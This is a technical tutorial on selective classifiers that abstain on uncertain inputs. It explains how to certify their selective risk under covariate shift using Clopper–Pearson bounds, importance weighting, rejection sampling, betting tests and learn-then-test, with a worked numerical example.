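# Selective classifiers with error guarantees under covariate shift

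## Abstaining classifiers, their error guarantees, and covariate shift

A selective classifier pairs a classifier with a rule that decides whether to answer or abstain on each input. A monitor for factory machines, for example, can label the recordings on which its confidence is high and send the rest to a human inspector. It then answers less often, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong. With a set of labelled examples, an operator can tune the rule so that the error rate among the answers provably stays below a chosen limit, except with a small, stated probability. The proof assumes that the labelled examples and the inputs seen in use come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when a fraud detector moves to a new country or an image classifier moves from photographs to drawings. The error rate may then exceed the limit even though neither the classifier nor the rule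 has changed.

Abstaining goes back to early work on pattern recognition, where Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system by assigning weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and optimizing under those weights. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model of abstention to Chow's 1970 paper. That model requires a cost for every mistake and every abstention. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) objected that in many applications nobody can specify these costs, and gave the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot as an example. They instead fixed the error rate and tried to answer as many inputs as that rate allowed.

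### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Let f be the classifier and g the rule, with g(x) = 1 when the system answers input x and g(x) = 0 when it abstains. In practice, g compares a confidence score with a threshold, and the system answers inputs that score above it (Heng and Soh, 2025, *Know When to Abstain*). A common score is the largest class probability from the last layer of a neural network. This score does not have to be an accurate probability, as long as it ranks likely errors near the bottom.

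Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the system answers, E[g(X)]. Selective risk is the error rate among answered inputs, E[ℓ·g(X)] / E[g(X)], where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Marginal risk is the fraction of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, E[ℓ·g(X)], which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

Marginal and selective risk can differ greatly. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets 30% of those wrong has a marginal risk of 6% and a selective risk of 30%. It would pass a 10% limit on marginal risk, yet anyone who receives an answer has a 30% chance that it is wrong. Extra abstention can never raise marginal risk, because it can only remove errors from the numerator and doesn't change the denominator. Selective risk falls only if the newly refused inputs have a higher error rate than the ones the system still answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues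 (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that most methods for controlling risk under shift certify marginal quantities, so the distinction matters throughout the literature on shifted data.

A system can also easily reach a low selective risk by answering almost nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore pair the risk limit with a coverage floor β, the minimum fraction of inputs the system must answer. They also set the selective risk of a system that answers nothing to infinity, so that refusing every input never counts as a success.

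"Coverage" has another meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of candidate labels for each input. There it usually means the chance that the set contains the true label. Calling that property "set validity" and its failure "miscoverage" is less likely to cause confusion.

### Certifying a threshold when source and target are the same

Suppose an operator has n labelled examples from the same distribution as the inputs met in use, and wants a selective risk of at most α, the risk limit. Choosing the most lenient threshold whose error rate on those examples is under α often gives a true risk above α. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested this uncertified rule in 100 simulated trials per setting, each with 200 labelled examples and a 5% limit. The rule exceeded the limit in 49% of trials when the underlying error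 rate was 10%, and in 73% when it was 30%. Searching over 200 candidate thresholds causes much of the problem, because it favours thresholds whose sample error rate happens to understate the true one.

A certified rule replaces the sample error rate with an upper bound on the true rate. Fix one threshold before looking at any labels, and suppose that k examples clear it, of which x are wrong. Each accepted example is wrong independently and with the same probability, namely the selective risk R, so x follows a binomial distribution with k trials. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the value b that solves

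$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{k}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{k-j}=\delta .$$

The bound b is the error rate at which the probability of x or fewer errors is δ, the failure probability. If R were higher than b, that probability would be below δ. Hence R ≤ b with probability at least 1−δ, and the operator may use the threshold if b ≤ α. Geifman and El-Yaniv take the bound from a 1992 paper by Gascuel and Caraux and call it the tightest possible in this setting. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies their method to identifying molecules from mass spectra and gives the bound its usual name.

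When none of the k accepted examples is wrong, the bound is b = 1−δ^(1/k). Certifying a 10% limit with δ = 0.1 at a single preset threshold then requires 22 accepted examples without an error. The requirement grows if the operator chooses the threshold after seeing the labels, because each additional threshold is another chance for a sample to have unusually few errors. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds considered. Zhou and Wang worked this out for 200 examples, each of which supplies a candidate threshold. With δ/200 at every candidate, the Clopper–Pearson bound needs 73 error-free accepted examples to certify 10%, and 149 to certify 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound that holds for any loss between 0 and 1, needs about 380 and 1,520, both more than the whole sample. In their simulation with a 10% underlying error rate and a 10% limit,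 the Clopper–Pearson rule certified an average coverage of 54.5%, while the Hoeffding rule certified none.

Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv, reduces this cost by looking at far fewer thresholds.

1. Sort the n labelled examples by confidence, so that each score is a candidate threshold.
2. Take the middle candidate, accept every example that scores at least as high, and count the errors among them.
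3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on those accepted examples, with δ/⌈log₂ n⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below α, continue in the half of the list with lower thresholds, where coverage is higher. Otherwise continue in the half with higher thresholds.
5. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, return the last threshold examined, together with its bound.

With 200 examples, the search takes eight rounds and allots δ/8 to each. As a result, 42 accepted examples without errors suffice for the 10% limit, whereas the full correction needs 73. The guarantee applies to the bound the algorithm returns, which Geifman and El-Yaniv warn can be far from the requested limit when the confidence score ranks inputs badly.

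Their proof sketch applies the binomial bound in each round as though the threshold had been fixed beforehand, then adds up the failure probabilities. From the second round on, however, the threshold depends on the errors in earlier rounds. For a fixed list of thresholds, this does not invalidate the guarantee as long as selective risk never decreases when the threshold is lowered. A mistaken pass must then occur on a single path, the one the search would follow if every safe threshold passed and every unsafe one failed, and that path contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ thresholds. A confidence score that ranks badly can violate this condition on selective risk. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives two alternatives that avoid the issue. An operator can apply the Bonferroni correction to the whole grid of thresholds, or choose the threshold on one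 part of the data and test it once, with the full δ, on another. Splitting the data removes the need for the correction but leaves fewer examples for the test.

On standard image benchmarks, coverage fell moderately on easy tasks and heavily on hard ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv used δ = 0.001 throughout, with about 5,000 labelled examples for the CIFAR sets and about 25,000 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, their network got 6.5% of images wrong without abstaining. With a 1% error limit, it covered 78.6% of held-out images with a measured selective risk of 0.92%. With a 2% limit, coverage was 21% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, the same limit gave 26% coverage when only the network's top guess counted and 59% when any of its top five could be right. The error rate on held-out images did not exceed the bound in any of their tests.

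### High-probability and average-case guarantees

The guarantees so far are high-probability guarantees, also known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the labelled calibration data, the resulting threshold has a selective risk of at most α. If the calibration data yield such a threshold, its risk stays within that limit for as long as the distribution does not change.

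Average-case guarantees, which most conformal methods give, have no separate δ. For selective classification, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states such a guarantee as a bound on the probability that the next answer is wrong, given that the system answers. This probability is over both the calibration data and the new input.

Neither an average-case guarantee nor a high-probability guarantee implies the other. Suppose calibration is equally likely to produce a threshold with 2% selective risk or one with 8%, both with the same coverage. The average risk is 5%, so the method meets an average-case limit of 5%, but an operator who calibrates once has a 50% chance of running at 8%. Now suppose the risk is 4% in nineteen calibrations out of twenty and 60% in the other. This method meets a 5% limit with δ = 0.05, but its average risk is 6.8%, because δ limits how often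 the risk exceeds 5% but not by how much. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) stress the first problem in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*. The average-case guarantee strictly applies to a procedure that recalibrates for every new input, so an operator who recalibrates only occasionally may spend long periods above the limit after one unlucky sample. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for prediction sets.

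### Covariate shift and the density ratio

The labelled calibration data come from a source distribution P, and the classifier is used on data from a target distribution Q. Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes, so p(x) differs from q(x), but the distribution of the label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this formulation to Shimodaira in 2000. They contrast it with target shift, in which the label distribution changes but the distribution of inputs under each label stays the same. Heng and Soh write that selective classification under covariate shift remains little explored, since most evaluations of abstaining classifiers use test data from the training distribution.

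Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in the source and target domains, so a fixed classifier is equally likely to err on a given input in either one. Only the frequency of the input changes. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), called the weight of x, measures this change. An input with a weight of 3 is three times as common in the target as in the source. The average weight over the source is always 1. Unlabelled target inputs cannot show whether p(y|x) is the same in both domains, because a change in p(y|x) alone would not affect them.

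The ratio bound B is an upper limit on w(x) over all inputs. If B is finite, every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. Zhou and Wang's grouped tests show what happens without this condition. They built six artificial groups, calibrated on three and tested on the other three, with δ = 0.1. With a 10% error limit, the Clopper–Pearson rule exceeded the limit in 27% of trials, compared with none when they mixed the groups at random. If the group label is part of the input, the density ratio is infinite on the three test groups. If the label is not part of the input, the chance of error at a given score differs between groups, so the shift is not a covariate shift. Reweighting the calibration data cannot restore the guarantee in either case.

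In the usual setting, the operator has n labelled examples from the source and m unlabelled inputs from the target, because labels in a new domain are often slow or expensive to obtain. The operator can estimate target coverage directly as the fraction of the m inputs that clear the threshold. Without labels, these inputs give no direct information about selective risk, so the only evidence about it comes from the source labels.

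Unequal weights also make estimates from those source labels less precise. The effective sample size, roughly n divided by the mean of the squared weights, is the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision. It equals n when all weights are 1 and shrinks as a few examples take on most of the weight.

### An example with familiar and unfamiliar questions

Suppose a question-answering system receives familiar and unfamiliar questions. Familiar questions make up 80% of the source and 40% of the target, and unfamiliar ones make up 20% and 60%. Within each kind, the distribution of questions and answers is the same in both domains. A familiar question has weight 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and an unfamiliar one has weight 0.60/0.20 = 3, so B = 3. The mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so 1,000 labelled source examples are about as informative as 500 labelled target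 examples.

With a lenient threshold, the classifier answers 90% of familiar questions, and 5% of those answers are wrong. It answers 50% of unfamiliar questions, and 20% of those answers are wrong. With a strict threshold, it answers 80% of familiar questions, with 4% wrong, and 20% of unfamiliar ones, with 10% wrong. On the source, the lenient threshold gives a coverage of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. The classifier answers 0.72 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 5.6% of all questions wrongly, so its selective risk is 5.6/82 = 6.8%. The remaining values come from repeating the calculation with the target's proportions, and then for the strict threshold.

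| Threshold | Domain | Coverage | Selective risk | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Source | 82% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Lenient | Target | 66% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Strict | Source | 68% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Strict | Target | 44% | 5.6% | 2.5% |

Suppose the operator sets a limit of 10% and has 1,000 labelled source examples that match these proportions exactly. At the lenient threshold, the system answers 820 of them and gets 56 wrong. With δ = 0.1 split across the ten rounds of Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 9.2%, so the threshold passes. The certificate is correct for the source, but nearly one answer in eight is wrong on the target.

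As n grows, the bound tightens towards 6.8%, so more source labels would make the operator more confident in a number that does not apply to the target. The sample represents the source population, and only a correction for the changed proportions can help. Here the weights 0.5 and 3 make that correction, but in a real application the operator has to estimate them.

The failure would not violate a 10% limit on marginal risk, since the lenient threshold's marginal risk on the target is 7.8%. When the system moves to the target, the strict threshold's selective risk rises from 4.4% to 5.6%, but its marginal risk falls from 3.0% to 2.5% because the system abstains more often on unfamiliar questions.

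The strict threshold meets the 10% limit on the target with some margin, but coverage there is 44%, compared with 66% for the looser threshold. A threshold between the two would probably meet the limit while answering more questions. To find it, the operator needs to know how selective risk on the target varies with the threshold, which depends on the weights. Without the weights, the operator can see coverage fall from 82% to 66% as the questions change, because counting abstentions requires no labels, but cannot see the error rate rise from 6.8% to 11.8%.

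## High-probability guarantees when the density ratio is known

An operator who knows the weight of every input can check the error rate on the target using only source labels. The operator can calculate these weights when they know the rule that divided inputs between the two domains. Almeida and colleagues created such a case by assigning each record in a bank-fraud dataset to a domain with a probability that depended on the client's credit-risk score but not on whether the record was fraudulent. The weight of a record is then the ratio of two known probabilities, times a constant. Most operators don't know such a rule, but the guarantees for estimated weights build on those for known weights, and the known case shows how many extra labels the shift requires even when the weights are exact.

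### Turning the risk limit into one weighted mean

Let S = g(X), which is 1 when the system answers, and L = ℓ, which is 1 when the classifier is wrong. The selective risk on the target is then E_Q[SL] / E_Q[S]. The operator could estimate it by dividing the total weight of the wrong answers in the source sample by the total weight of all answers. But both totals vary from sample to sample, and the binomial bound does not apply to their ratio. Bounding the two totals separately would mean splitting δ between them.

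The operator only needs to know whether the ratio is at most α, and this question has a simpler form. As long as the system answers some target inputs, E_Q[S] is positive, so multiplying both sides by it gives

$$\frac{E_Q[SL]}{E_Q[S]}\le\alpha \iff E_Q[S(L-\alpha)]\le 0 \iff E_P[w\,S\,(L-\alpha)]\le 0 .$$

The last step relies on covariate shift. The probability of a pair (x, y) is p(x)p(y|x) in the source and q(x)p(y|x) in the target. Multiplying the first by w(x) = q(x)/p(x) gives the second, so an average over the source weighted by w(x) equals an unweighted average over the target.

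The right-hand condition concerns the mean of Z = wS(L−α), which the operator can compute for every labelled source example. An abstention contributes 0, a wrong answer contributes w(1−α), and a right answer contributes −wα. With a 10% limit (α = 0.1), one wrong answer offsets nine right answers of the same weight.

In the example with familiar and unfamiliar questions, weighting changes the result for the lenient threshold. Familiar questions contribute 0.036 − 0.1 × 0.72 = −0.036 to the unweighted source mean, and unfamiliar ones contribute 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.01. The total is −0.026, so the threshold appears safe. With weights of 0.5 and 3, the contributions become −0.018 and +0.030. The total is +0.012, so the threshold correctly fails, since its target selective risk is 11.8%. For the strict threshold, the weighted mean is −0.0192, consistent with its target selective risk of 5.6%.

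Theorem 9 of Almeida and colleagues covers a larger family of risks, namely any expected loss conditional on an event. They apply it to the false positive rate, where the event is that the true label is negative, and to the false discovery rate, where the event is that the classifier flags the item. Selective risk is the case in which the event is that the system answers. The theorem replaces the original loss with

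$$L' = w\,\bigl(L\,S+\alpha(1-S)\bigr)$$

and tests whether the source mean of L' exceeds α. Abstained inputs receive the value α, so they neither help nor hurt on average. Since the mean weight over the source is 1, the condition E_P[L'] > α reduces to E_P[wS(L−α)] > 0. Liu and colleagues confirm that choosing the answered inputs as the conditioning event yields exactly the selective risk. They credit the linear form itself to earlier work on data without shift.

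The linear form tests one value of α at a time. To get an upper bound on the target risk at a single preset threshold, an operator can repeat the test for different values of α and report the smallest that passes.

### The crude bound

The simplest method uses only the ratio bound B, not individual weights. No input is more than B times as common in the target as in the source, so the fraction of target inputs that the system answers wrongly is at most B times the same fraction in the source. Park and colleagues use this method as one of their baselines for prediction sets. To keep miscoverage on the target below a limit, they require the Clopper–Pearson bound on source miscoverage to stay below that limit divided by B.

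Unlike miscoverage, which is a marginal quantity, selective risk is divided by coverage. The crude bound on the target selective risk is therefore B·E_P[SL] / E_Q[S], and the operator can estimate the target coverage E_Q[S] from unlabelled inputs. Multiplying the source selective risk by B, which would give 3 × 4.4% = 13% for the strict threshold, does not give a valid bound in general, because the target selective risk also rises when the system answers fewer of the easy inputs under the target distribution.

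At the strict threshold, the system answers 2.96% of source inputs wrongly and covers 44% of the target. The crude bound is 3 × 2.96 / 44, or about 20%, so an operator with a 10% risk limit must reject the threshold even though its true target risk is 5.6%. More labels would not lower the bound, because it already uses the exact error rate. The bound is too high because it gives every error the maximum weight of 3, while about 86% of the source errors are on familiar questions, which have a weight of 0.5.

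### Rejection sampling

The second method, from Park and colleagues, uses rejection sampling (von Neumann, 1951) to convert part of the source sample into a target sample.

1. For each labelled source example, draw a random number V between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the example if V ≤ w/B, and discard it otherwise.
3. Treat the survivors as labelled target data. Count the answers and the errors among them, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound.

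An input x is drawn and survives with density p(x)·w(x)/B = q(x)/B. Dividing by the overall survival rate, 1/B, gives q(x), so the surviving inputs follow the target distribution exactly. Under covariate shift, the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in source and target, so the survivors' labels follow the target distribution too. The binomial argument for unshifted data then applies without modification.

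In the example, a familiar question survives with probability 0.5/3 = 1/6 and an unfamiliar one always survives. A source sample of 528 questions contains about 422 familiar and 106 unfamiliar ones. About 70 of the familiar questions and all of the unfamiliar ones survive, 176 in total. Of these, 40% are familiar, as in the target.

Rejection sampling keeps n/B examples on average, so a large B wastes most of the labels, even if only a few inputs have weights near B. The result also depends on the random numbers drawn, so two operators with the same labelled data can reach different decisions. Park and colleagues draw the random numbers once and use them for every threshold, and the failure probability δ in their guarantee covers the randomness of both the data and the draw.

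### Direct weighting and the betting test

Direct weighting keeps every labelled example and tests whether the mean of Z is above 0. Theorem 7 of Almeida and colleagues justifies this test by showing that any valid p-value for a statement about the weighted source mean is also valid for the equivalent statement about the target mean. Here, a p-value is a number computed from the calibration data. If the threshold is unsafe, its p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ. The operator certifies a threshold when its p-value is at most δ.

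The Clopper–Pearson bound no longer works after weighting, because Z takes many values instead of two. Hoeffding's inequality still works, but it depends only on the range of Z, not on how rarely Z takes its extreme values. In the example, Z ranges from −0.3 to 2.7, a width of 3, while its mean is only 0.0192 below zero. Certifying the strict threshold with Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 therefore takes about 36,600 source examples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) controls an importance-weighted risk over a finite grid of settings, and its allowance for sampling error also grows linearly with the weight bound. If that term shrinks as 1/√n, as Hoeffding's does, tripling the weight bound requires nine times as many labels for the same precision.

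Almeida and colleagues use a test that adapts to the variance, which they take from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. The test imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of wealth and bets, one labelled example at a time, that the threshold is safe. For the linear form of the risk limit, the wealth after i examples is

$$K_i=\prod_{j=1}^{i}\left(1-\nu_j\,\frac{Z_j}{B}\right),\qquad Z_j=w_jS_j(L_j-\alpha),$$

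where ν_j, a number between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet on example j. The gambler must choose it before seeing that example, using only the earlier ones. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call this wealth the capital process. Its p-value is 1 divided by the highest wealth reached.

We divide by B because the test requires observations between 0 and 1. Z lies between −αB and (1−α)B, so (Z + αB)/B lies between 0 and 1, and it has mean α exactly when Z has mean 0. The formula subtracts α from this rescaled value, which leaves Z/B. No factor can then be negative, so the gambler cannot lose more than the whole stake.

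With B = 3, α = 10% and a bet size of 0.5, the wealth changes as follows:

| Source example | Weight | Z | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right answer | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.008 |
| Familiar, wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.925 |
| Unfamiliar, right answer | 3 | −0.30 | 1.050 |
| Unfamiliar, wrong answer | 3 | 2.70 | 0.550 |
| Any abstention | 0.5 or 3 | 0 | 1 |

The gambler needs about twelve right answers to unfamiliar questions to recover from one wrong answer to an unfamiliar question.

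If the threshold is unsafe, the mean of Z is positive and the expected value of each factor, given the past, is less than 1, so the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, which applies to fair and losing games, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The operator can therefore certify the threshold as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05, and the probability of certifying an unsafe threshold is at most δ. If the threshold is safe, a sensible betting strategy makes the wealth grow.

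The guarantee holds for any betting strategy that uses only past examples, but a poor strategy certifies fewer safe thresholds. The rule that Almeida and colleagues use is

$$\nu_j=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n\,\hat\sigma^2_{j-1}}}\right\},$$

where σ̂²_{j−1} is an estimate of the variance of the rescaled values from the first j−1 examples. When the values vary little, the gambler bets more and the wealth grows faster. This is how the test takes advantage of a low variance, which Hoeffding's inequality ignores.

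The order of the examples can invalidate the test when the source combines several datasets, such as different types of images. If the operator processes one dataset after another and the first has a low error rate, the wealth may pass 1/δ before the operator reaches the harder data. Shuffling the data prevents this. Almeida and colleagues suggest shuffling many times and averaging the resulting wealth processes, which also reduces the influence of any single order. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note, for a related betting process, that only the final wealth carries the guarantee after averaging over shuffles, so the operator can no longer use the highest wealth reached along the way.

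B must be large enough to keep every rescaled value at or below 1, or the proof fails, but an unnecessarily large B shrinks the largest permitted bet and makes the wealth grow more slowly. Almeida and colleagues found that the test became more conservative as they increased B to up to three times its original value. A p-value based on the normal approximation did not change because it does not use B, but it is valid only for large samples.

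### How many labels the strict threshold needs

The normal approximation makes the methods easy to compare, because it depends only on the mean and the variance of Z. An operator who tests one preset threshold at δ = 0.05 certifies it when the sample mean plus 1.645 standard errors is at most 0. If the sample mean equals the true mean, certification requires 1.645² × variance / mean² examples.

Suppose first that the operator had labelled target examples. Every weight would be 1, and Z would be 0.9 for a wrong answer, −0.1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. At the strict threshold, 2.48% of target inputs receive a wrong answer and 41.52% a right one. The mean of Z² is therefore 0.0248 × 0.81 + 0.4152 × 0.01 = 0.0242, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.0192², leaves a variance of 0.0239.

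For weighted source examples, the mean of Z² includes the squared weights. Answered familiar questions contribute 0.25 × (0.0256 × 0.81 + 0.6144 × 0.01) = 0.0067 to this mean. Answered unfamiliar ones contribute 9 × (0.004 × 0.81 + 0.036 × 0.01) = 0.0324, although they make up only 4% of the source. Subtracting the squared mean of Z gives a variance of 0.0388. With rejection sampling, each accepted example has the same variance as a target example, but only one source example in three is accepted.

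| Labelled data | Variance of Z | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target examples | 0.0239 | 176 |
| Source examples, direct weighting | 0.0388 | 285 |
| Source examples, rejection sampling | 0.0239 per survivor | 528 |

With these numbers, a test under the normal approximation would certify the threshold about half the time, since the sample mean is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean. To certify it 80% of the time, each method would need about 2.3 times as many examples.

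The form of the weighted loss also affects how many source examples the operator needs. The loss L' in Theorem 9 gives an abstained input the value αw, so its sample mean fluctuates with the weights of abstained inputs. In the example, L' has variance 0.0507, and the operator would need about 372 source examples. Using Z for the same condition reduces this to 285, because abstentions always contribute 0. Theorem 7 of Almeida and colleagues also covers Z, with S(L−α) as the loss and 0 as the limit.

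### Effective sample size

The extra labels that weighting requires come from the variation in the weights, which lowers the effective sample size. For a given sample of weights, its formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{E_P[w^2]}$$

where the approximation uses the fact that the mean weight is 1. In the example, the effective sample size is n/2.

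The mean squared weight over the source equals the mean weight over the target, which is at most B. The effective sample size of weighting is therefore at least n/B, the expected number of examples that rejection sampling keeps, and it can be much larger. Suppose that 0.1% of source inputs have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of about 0.95. The mean squared weight is then about 3.4, so weighting has an effective sample size of about n/3.4, and rejection sampling keeps n/50 examples on average.

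An effective sample size of n/2 suggests that the strict threshold needs twice as many source examples as target examples, or about 352. The count is actually 285 under the normal approximation, because the effective sample size formula includes the weights of all inputs, while the variance of Z depends only on the inputs that the system answers. At the strict threshold, the system abstains on 80% of unfamiliar questions, which have large weights. But wrong answers affect the variance more than right ones, and nearly half the wrong answers on the target are to unfamiliar questions, so abstaining removes only part of the need for extra source examples.

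Liu and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory. The variance term in their upper bound depends on E_P[w²S], the mean squared weight restricted to answered inputs, and not on the effective sample size over all inputs. In a family of simulated problems, they measured how many labelled examples a certificate with estimated weights required. That number had a rank correlation of 0.936 with a normalized version of the restricted quantity, E_P[w²S] / (E_P[wS])², but only 0.026 with the effective sample size over all inputs. They limit this finding to the family they tested and leave open whether a separation between the two quantities can be proved. Still, a low effective sample size over the whole source does not rule out a useful certificate if the system abstains on most of the heavily weighted inputs.

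### Exact tests need more labels than the normal approximation

The figures of 285 and 528 compare variances, and both exact tests need more labels. The difference is larger for the betting test.

When 176 examples survive rejection sampling, the system answers about 77 of them and gets 4.3 wrong on average, but the binomial test at δ = 0.05 allows only three errors. With 116 answers, the test allows six errors and the expected number is 6.5, so the system passes about half the time. Getting 116 answers takes about 264 survivors, which requires about 790 source examples.

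For the betting test, the best constant bet raises the logarithm of the wealth by an average of about 0.00275 per source example, so the average reaches ln 20 (about 3.0) after roughly 1,090 examples. Some samples get there sooner because the test uses the highest wealth reached, but the gambler doesn't know the best bet in advance. Growth is slow because a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question, though rare, can lose the gambler a large share of the wealth. To limit that loss, the gambler has to bet less on every example.

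Direct weighting therefore loses its advantage in this example, and rejection sampling may need fewer labels. With B = 3, rejection sampling keeps a third of the data and can use the binomial bound, which is very tight for losses of 0 or 1. A larger B caused by a small group of inputs hurts rejection sampling more, as the example with a weight of 50 suggests, although it also limits the bets. Weighting was generally less conservative in the experiments of Almeida and colleagues, but they acknowledge that rejection sampling may be less conservative in individual cases. They suggest research on choosing the better method automatically. An operator cannot run both tests at δ and keep the better result, because two chances to pass can double the failure probability.

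### Choosing among many thresholds

The calculations so far concern one threshold chosen in advance, but an operator usually wants the threshold with the highest coverage among many. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treat this as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. They fix a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data, compute a p-value for each, and apply a procedure that limits the probability of certifying any unsafe threshold to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold is therefore safe, and the operator may choose any of them, even after inspecting the same data. For a selective classifier under shift, the natural choice is the certified threshold at which the classifier answers the most unlabelled target inputs.

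Almeida and colleagues combine this framework with weighted losses and call the result importance-weighted learn-then-test. The original proof requires only that each p-value is valid, so weighted p-values can replace the unweighted ones without other changes. Rejection sampling also works, using one set of accepted samples for all thresholds.

By the union bound, the probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so the Bonferroni correction is valid for any list of candidate thresholds in any order, but it requires more labels. Under the normal approximation, the number of source examples needed for the strict threshold rises from 285 to about 700 with ten candidate thresholds and about 1,600 with a thousand.

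Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds by ordering them in advance. The operator first tests the threshold that seems most likely to be safe, usually a strict one, at the full δ. If it passes, the operator tests the next at the full δ, and so on until the first failure. Every threshold before the failure is certified. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes the same process for lists of recommendations, which start short and grow until a longer list would exceed the error limit.

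The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails its test, so it can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the list passes. That is a single test at level δ, so the probability of certifying any unsafe threshold is at most δ, however long the list is. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives essentially this argument. The argument does not assume that the thresholds after the first unsafe one are also unsafe, whereas the binary search of Geifman and El-Yaniv requires such an assumption about how risk changes with the threshold.

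The order still affects how many thresholds the procedure certifies, because selective risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose that a third, very strict threshold in the example answers only 10% of familiar questions, with 2% wrong, and 5% of unfamiliar ones, with 30% wrong, because the classifier is confident but wrong on a few unfamiliar topics. Its selective risk on the source is 5.1%, slightly above the strict threshold's 4.4%. On the target, where unfamiliar questions are more common, its selective risk is 14%, compared with 5.6% for the strict threshold. A fixed sequence that starts at the very strict threshold will usually stop immediately and certify nothing, although the next threshold is safe. Marginal risk and miscoverage do not have this problem. A larger prediction set never misses a label that a smaller one contains, so Park and colleagues can pick their threshold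 without correcting for multiple tests.

Very strict thresholds also leave few answers for estimating the error rate. In an ImageNet experiment without shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images and a grid of about a thousand thresholds, and dropped every threshold at which the classifier answered fewer than 25 images. Under shift, an operator can use unlabelled target inputs to find a starting threshold with enough coverage.

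When the safest region is uncertain, the operator can start from several points in the list and divide δ equally among them. With 20 starting points, each sequence runs at δ/20, a smaller correction than for a thousand thresholds. Alternatively, the operator can use part of the labelled data to find a good order and the rest to run the tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed sequences, including those with several starting points, gave large gains over the Bonferroni correction.

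Learn-then-test can also handle a coverage floor. For each threshold, the operator computes one p-value for the claim that target selective risk exceeds α and another for the claim that target coverage is below β, then uses the larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this maximum is a valid p-value for the claim that at least one requirement fails, so the operator does not have to divide δ between the requirements. The floor makes the testing order harder to choose. With a risk limit of 10% and a coverage floor of 50%, the strict threshold in the example fails because it covers 44% of the target, and the lenient one fails because its selective risk is 11.8%. A fixed sequence has to start between them, at a point chosen without using the labels reserved for the test.

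## Average-case guarantees from weighted conformal methods

Conformal methods treat the next target input as one more member of the calibration sample and bound its expected loss. Unlike the high-probability tests, they do not need a ratio bound, a failure probability or a plan for searching the thresholds. They usually need fewer labels, but they guarantee less about the particular threshold an operator ends up using.

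### Exchangeable and weighted exchangeable data

Random variables are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from a single distribution. Suppose an operator scores n labelled examples and one new example by how badly each one's true label fits the model's prediction. If all n+1 examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ smallest with probability at least 1−α. Conformal prediction outputs every label whose score would be among those smallest, so the resulting set contains the true label with probability at least 1−α, however poor the model is.

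Under covariate shift the new example comes from the target, and the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced a weaker property that still holds. Variables are weighted exchangeable if their joint density factorizes as

$$f(v_1,\dots,v_{n+1})=\prod_{i=1}^{n+1}w_i(v_i)\cdot g(v_1,\dots,v_{n+1}),$$

where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. With n source examples and one target example, w_i equals 1 for the source examples and the density ratio w for the target one. Now suppose someone sees the n+1 examples without knowing which of them came from the target. Example i is the target one with probability

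$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}w(x_j)} .$$

In the running example, one unfamiliar question with weight 3 and four familiar questions with weight 0.5 each have a total weight of 5. The unfamiliar question is therefore the target question with probability 60%, compared with 20% without shift.

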